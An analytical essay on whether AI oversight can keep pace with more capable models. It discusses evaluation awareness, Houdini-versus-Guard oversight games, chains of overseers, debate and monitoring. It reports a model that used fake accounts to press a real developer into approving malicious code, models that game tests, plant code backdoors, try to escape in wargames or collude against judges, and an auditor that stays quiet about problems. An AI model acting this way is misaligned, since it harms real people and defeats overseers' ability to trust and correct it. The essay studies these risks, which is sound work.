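Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk who is married to Anthropic's president, calls this "the Lance Armstrong problem" in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*. When professional cycling cracked down on drugs, Armstrong seemed unusually clean because he had an unusually sophisticated operation for hiding his drug use.

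### Models that recognise tests

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a test in which a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This figure doesn't show how often the model changed its behaviour as a result.

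Anthropic uses a stricter measure in its own audits, counting a transcript only if the model's internal activity links recognition of a test to a concrete choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that the share by this measure was 43 percent for Mythos 5.2, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 32 percent for Opus 5. Recognition would do no harm if a model behaved the same way whether or not it recognised the test. But cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about how recognition changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the audit results for the effect of recognition.

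A model can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected with the test. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

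Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. They also warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder.

Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models recognized the test. Programmers rarely have this problem with a bug, because if a program no longer crashes on an input that used to crash it, they have good evidence that the patch worked.

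Firefox's old code also stayed the same while the models that searched it improved. An AI model under oversight usually improves along with its overseer, so the overseer's success depends on the gap in capability between them rather than on how capable the overseer is.

### Oversight as a game

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how the capability gap between an overseer and an AI affects oversight. They treated oversight as a game in which a Houdini tries to get past a Guard. Language models played both roles against one another, and the researchers rated each model separately in each role.

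The ratings use the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Guard rated 1,000 has an even chance of winning against a Houdini with the same rating. Against a Houdini rated 1,400, its chance is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9 percent. If both ratings rise by 1,000 points, its chance is still about 9 percent.

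Engels and colleagues then asked how skill in these games depends on general ability. For general ability they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. They assumed that skill in a role, E, depends on the general rating, g, in three stages:

- E stays at a low level, E₁, while g is below some threshold g₁, because the model is too weak to play properly.
- Between g₁ and a higher threshold g₂, E = E₁ + α(g − g₁), so skill rises in a straight line with slope α.
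- Above g₂, E stays at a high level, E₂. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however intelligent they are.

They checked this pattern with a simple counting game. Players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The models wrote programs to play it. As expected, the models' ratings were flat at first, then rose, then levelled off once they had found the winning strategy, although some of the weaker models didn't fit the pattern well.

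The slope α may differ between the two roles, which can make it harder for an overseer to keep up. Suppose a Guard and a Houdini have equal general ability and are both rated 1,000 in some game. Both then gain 400 points of general ability. If the Houdini's slope is 1 and the Guard's is 0.5, the Houdini's rating rises to 1,400 and the Guard's to 1,200, so the Guard's chance of winning falls from 50 to 24 percent. With the slopes reversed, it rises to 76 percent. An overseer that matches the other model's general progress can therefore still fall behind if intelligence helps more with evasion than with detection.

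### Four games

In the party game Mafia, one player is secretly in the Mafia and eliminates the others one at a time. The five villagers, who are the Guards, talk and vote to work out who it is.

In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds. The judge is the Guard and must pick the right answer without access to any source text the debaters may be arguing about.

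In Backdoor Code, the Houdini changes a working program so that it gives a wrong result for one specific input. The Houdini succeeds only if the program still passes its original tests and the Guard notices nothing suspicious in at least three of five inspections.

In Wargames, one model, the Houdini, plays an AI that wants to escape from a fictional company, and another, the Guard, plays the company's monitor. A third model narrates what happens over five simulated months and decides whether the AI escaped.

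| Game | Guards' skill as general ability rises | Houdinis' skill as general ability rises | Chance of successful oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | rises faster than the Houdinis' | rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | rises | stays flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | rises slowly | rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | rises | stays roughly flat | 9.4% |

The last column assumes that the final model's general rating is 400 points above the first overseer's, and that people use the best possible chain of overseers between the two. Debate's 51.7 percent chance is by far the highest of the four, but it is hardly better than guessing, since a judge who flips a coin wins half the time.

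In three of the games, Guards gained more from general ability than Houdinis did, which supports the intelligence claim. But gaining more doesn't help an overseer much if it starts far behind. In Wargames the Houdinis barely improved, so the 9.4 percent must come mostly from how weak the Guards were to begin with.

These percentages are also extrapolations. The 14 models had general ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, so no Guard faced a Houdini 400 points above it. Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines and assumed that skill never levels off.

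This assumption is especially doubtful for Backdoor Code. In the actual games, even the strongest Houdinis won only about half the time against the weakest Guards. Stronger Houdinis did better because more of their backdoors worked, but the working ones were no harder to detect. Once nearly every backdoor works, Houdinis can improve only by hiding them better, and the experiment found no sign that they were learning to. The 10 percent figure may therefore be too pessimistic for small programs like these. But real attacks can spread across many files, and the strongest model in the study was a version of GPT-4o, which is far weaker than the models of late 2026.

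The flat line for Houdinis in Wargames may be partly due to the game itself. The models all used similar strategies, and the narrator kept returning to the same ideas. In 12 percent of the transcripts, the AI was trying to manipulate a scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma. Telling a story about an escape is also very different from carrying one out.

### Chains of overseers

If a trusted model can't oversee a much stronger one directly, it might oversee a slightly stronger one, which could then oversee the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

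In the simplest case, both roles improve one for one with general ability. Let d be the gap in general rating between the first overseer and the final model, and n the number of links. Let h be the Guard's head start, which is how far a Guard's rating exceeds a Houdini's when the two have the same general ability. The chance that the whole chain holds is

[1 + 10^((d/n − h)/400)]^(−n)

For a gap of 800 points, this gives:

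| Links in the chain | No head start | Head start of 400 points | Head start of 800 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25% | 83% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33% | 88% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 23% | 85% |

A chain helps when the game favours the Guard. With a head start of 400 points, four links raise the chance of success from 9 to 33 percent. Adding more links lowers it again, because each one is another chance to fail. Engels and colleagues proved that a single link is best when the Guard has no head start.

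The calculation treats each link as independent and assumes that a Guard's victory makes the next model trustworthy. But a Guard can win by catching a model that has planted a backdoor, and none of the games includes the further step of turning that model into a reliable overseer. Small steps also pair models that are likely to resemble each other, and Goel and colleagues found that AI judges overrate models that make mistakes like their own.

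Developers would have to repeat the process for each new generation of AI. Suppose they do so at intervals of length τ, each attempt fails with probability q, and any failure is permanent. The chance that they are still in control after time t is then (1 − q)^(t/τ). With a 10 percent risk per generation and a new generation every six months, that chance falls to one half in a little over three years. For comparison, the US limit for nuclear reactors is one chance in 10,000 of core damage per year.

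All the Houdinis in these experiments misbehaved because researchers told them to. A model that developed harmful aims during training might use other methods, or behave well until it had a good opportunity.

### Debate with a weaker judge

Developers could use debate when the judge can't check an answer directly. A weak judge may be unable to tell whether a long argument is sound, but an opponent as capable as the speaker can point out a flawed step.

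Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, had tested this a year earlier with judges that were weaker than the debaters. They compared debate with consultancy, where a single AI argues for an answer and the judge questions it. When the AIs could choose which answer to defend, judges accepted the wrong answer less often in debate than in consultancy. Stronger debaters also made the judges more accurate, though the improvement was smaller than in previous studies.

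This fits the flat line Engels and colleagues found for debaters. A more persuasive model poses little danger to the judge if an equally persuasive one argues against it. However, on one of the four question sets that Engels and colleagues used, more capable judges did hardly any better than weaker ones.

Both studies depend on the debaters really opposing each other. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge, and that some positions may be easier to argue for whether or not they are true.

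### AI systems that check one another

Karnofsky hopes this kind of competition could protect people more generally. He compares humanity to an eight-year-old who has inherited a huge company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can't evaluate the candidates' plans, but could have the candidates criticise one another and then check only the basic facts.

Developers could reward the critics differently from the models they criticise. One model might earn rewards for answers that people rate highly, and another for showing that such an answer is misleading. Karnofsky also imagines models trained only to find and patch vulnerabilities. A model that kept a vulnerability secret for later use would score badly, particularly if other models were competing to find any it had not reported.

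AI tools now find vulnerabilities in Firefox and curl much as Karnofsky imagined, but reported software bugs are unusually easy to verify. If a model reports a memory error in Firefox, a test either triggers it or doesn't. No comparable test shows whether a model is being deceptive. Karnofsky concedes that a debate on that question could soon become too difficult for people to judge, and that the systems might coordinate, for example if an auditor could best pursue its own aims by staying quiet about the worst problems. He would make this harder by using many different systems, including some with deliberately limited abilities, so that a deceptive model would have to fool all of them.

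John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks plans that rely on one AI to oversee a more capable one are bad even if nobody can name the flaw in them. In *Godzilla Strategies*, he compares them to asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. He argues that something unforeseen always goes wrong and that these plans can't recover from it. People rely on an AI overseer because they can't see the problems themselves, so they won't notice when it misses one.

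Several readers replied that engineers routinely build reliable machines from unreliable parts. One worked for a data-storage company whose products use extra check data to detect and repair errors in failing hardware.

Like any redundancy, this works only if the parts mostly fail independently. Another reader pointed out that a checksum, a short number computed from a file, reveals accidental damage but not deliberate tampering, because whoever changes the file can also change the checksum. An AI that looks for ways around its overseer is more like the person who tampers. Wentworth added that alignment has nothing like the solid mathematical theory behind error correction.

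The storage engineer's proposal is more defensible if the overseer can only switch the other AI off. If the overseer misses a problem, people are no worse off than without it, unless it has made them careless. If it notices the problem, they may be able to find out what went wrong. The main danger arises if developers then retrain the other AI until it no longer triggers the switch, because this may only teach it to avoid detection.

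Wentworth answered that he was mostly objecting to plans that rely on one AI supervising another as the main protection. This position is more moderate than his monster analogy, and it allows AI overseers as one safeguard among several. He still warned that an extra safeguard helps only if it doesn't create new ways to fail.

He scorned chains of overseers. When a reader suggested starting with a policeman and working up through slightly stronger officers, he replied that a hundred levels would only guarantee that something went wrong. The calculation by Engels and colleagues suggests he is right when overseers have no head start, and too pessimistic when they have a large one. Another reader suggested several interlocking chains, so that people could survive a single broken link. Engels and colleagues did not model this.

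Another reply was that weaker parties often do well when stronger ones compete for their support, as voters do in elections and small states do between great powers. Wentworth doubts this would last. Voters benefit because politicians need their votes, but he expects AI systems somewhat beyond human level to need little that people could offer.

He has no such objection to AI that assists human researchers, because people can still notice mistakes, but he questions how much it would help. In *utilizing ai for alignment*, Eli recounts suggesting to him that AI too weak to be dangerous could do at least half the work of alignment research. Wentworth replied that doubling researchers' productivity probably wouldn't determine whether they succeed, because they will either solve the problem anyway or fall short by more than a factor of ten. Eli thought AI might do 90 percent of the work or more.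 If human effort is what limits progress, AI doing 90 percent of the work would speed up research at most tenfold, which is still slightly too little on Wentworth's estimate.

### Designs that survive a change in capability

Scott Garrabrant writes in *Robustness to Scale* that a design for an AI system should keep working, or at least fail gracefully, if the AI turns out much more capable than expected, if it turns out less capable, or if one part of it improves faster than another.

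Uneven improvement is the most relevant of these to oversight. Garrabrant describes a system in which one part proposes plans and another checks them for problems. If the proposer improves faster than the checker, it may start to find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. The checker would then approve those plans, and the system would appear from the outside to be working.

The alignment researcher adamShimi replied that there is no general reason to expect the parts to differ much in power, especially if developers train both in the same way. This is reasonable for general ability. But in the experiments by Engels and colleagues, the same models played both roles, and their skill as Guards and as Houdinis grew at different rates. Two parts built from one model could therefore become less evenly matched as that model improved.

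One could also object that Garrabrant asks too much, since hardly any safeguard works at every level of capability and an imperfect one may still be useful for years. He accepts this, writing that people may have to rely on designs that are not very robust and "be careful not to push them too far". To follow that advice, developers need to know how large a gap in capability their overseer can handle, and Engels and colleagues have made an early attempt to find out.

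### Detection instead of prevention

The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues on his blog, Windows on Theory, that for truly dangerous uses, detecting misbehaviour matters more than preventing it. A former colleague of his used to say that burglars avoid a house because of its alarm, not its lock. An attacker who faces only refusals can keep trying until one request succeeds, but if someone investigates suspicious requests, he has to avoid notice every time. If each request has a 10 percent chance of being detected, an attacker who needs 20 requests has a 12 percent chance of escaping notice.

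Barak is writing mainly about people who misuse AI, but the same reasoning applies to a model that needs many steps to do serious harm. The reasoning is weaker if the steps aren't independent, because a model that has found a kind of action its monitor overlooks can repeat it.

A monitor can also have a lower threshold for suspicion than a filter, because raising a flag doesn't interrupt honest users. But somebody has to investigate the flags and sort the false alarms from the real ones, much as curl's maintainers do with bug reports. If a monitor flags 1 percent of harmless actions, a million harmless actions will produce 10,000 false alarms. Barak accepts that safety may require more computing for monitoring than for the work itself. He also recognises that constant monitoring threatens privacy and could help governments to control their populations.

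An alarm is useful only if someone can respond in time, and a very capable AI might need to succeed just once. Barak answers that the damage depends on how powerful a misaligned AI is relative to everyone else. North Korea's present weapons might have let it rule the world 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated because others are stronger. He thinks humanity could likewise survive a hostile superintelligence if well-behaved systems of similar ability outweighed it. One reader objected that the number of people a single evil person can kill seems to rise with technology. Barak's argument also depends on most of the powerful systems being well behaved, which people would first have to establish through oversight.

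AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 interviews with experts, divides oversight into audits before release, monitoring during use and investigation after an incident. Models that can tell when they are being tested mainly make the audits less reliable, so oversight depends more on monitoring. In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that it found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents. OpenAI responded that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

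Monitoring more runs is probably the easier part of the problem. Developers typically have one leading model review another's actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them, so the monitor depends on that reasoning accurately reflecting what the monitored model will do. AISI reported on 2 December 2026 that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening in the models it tested before release.
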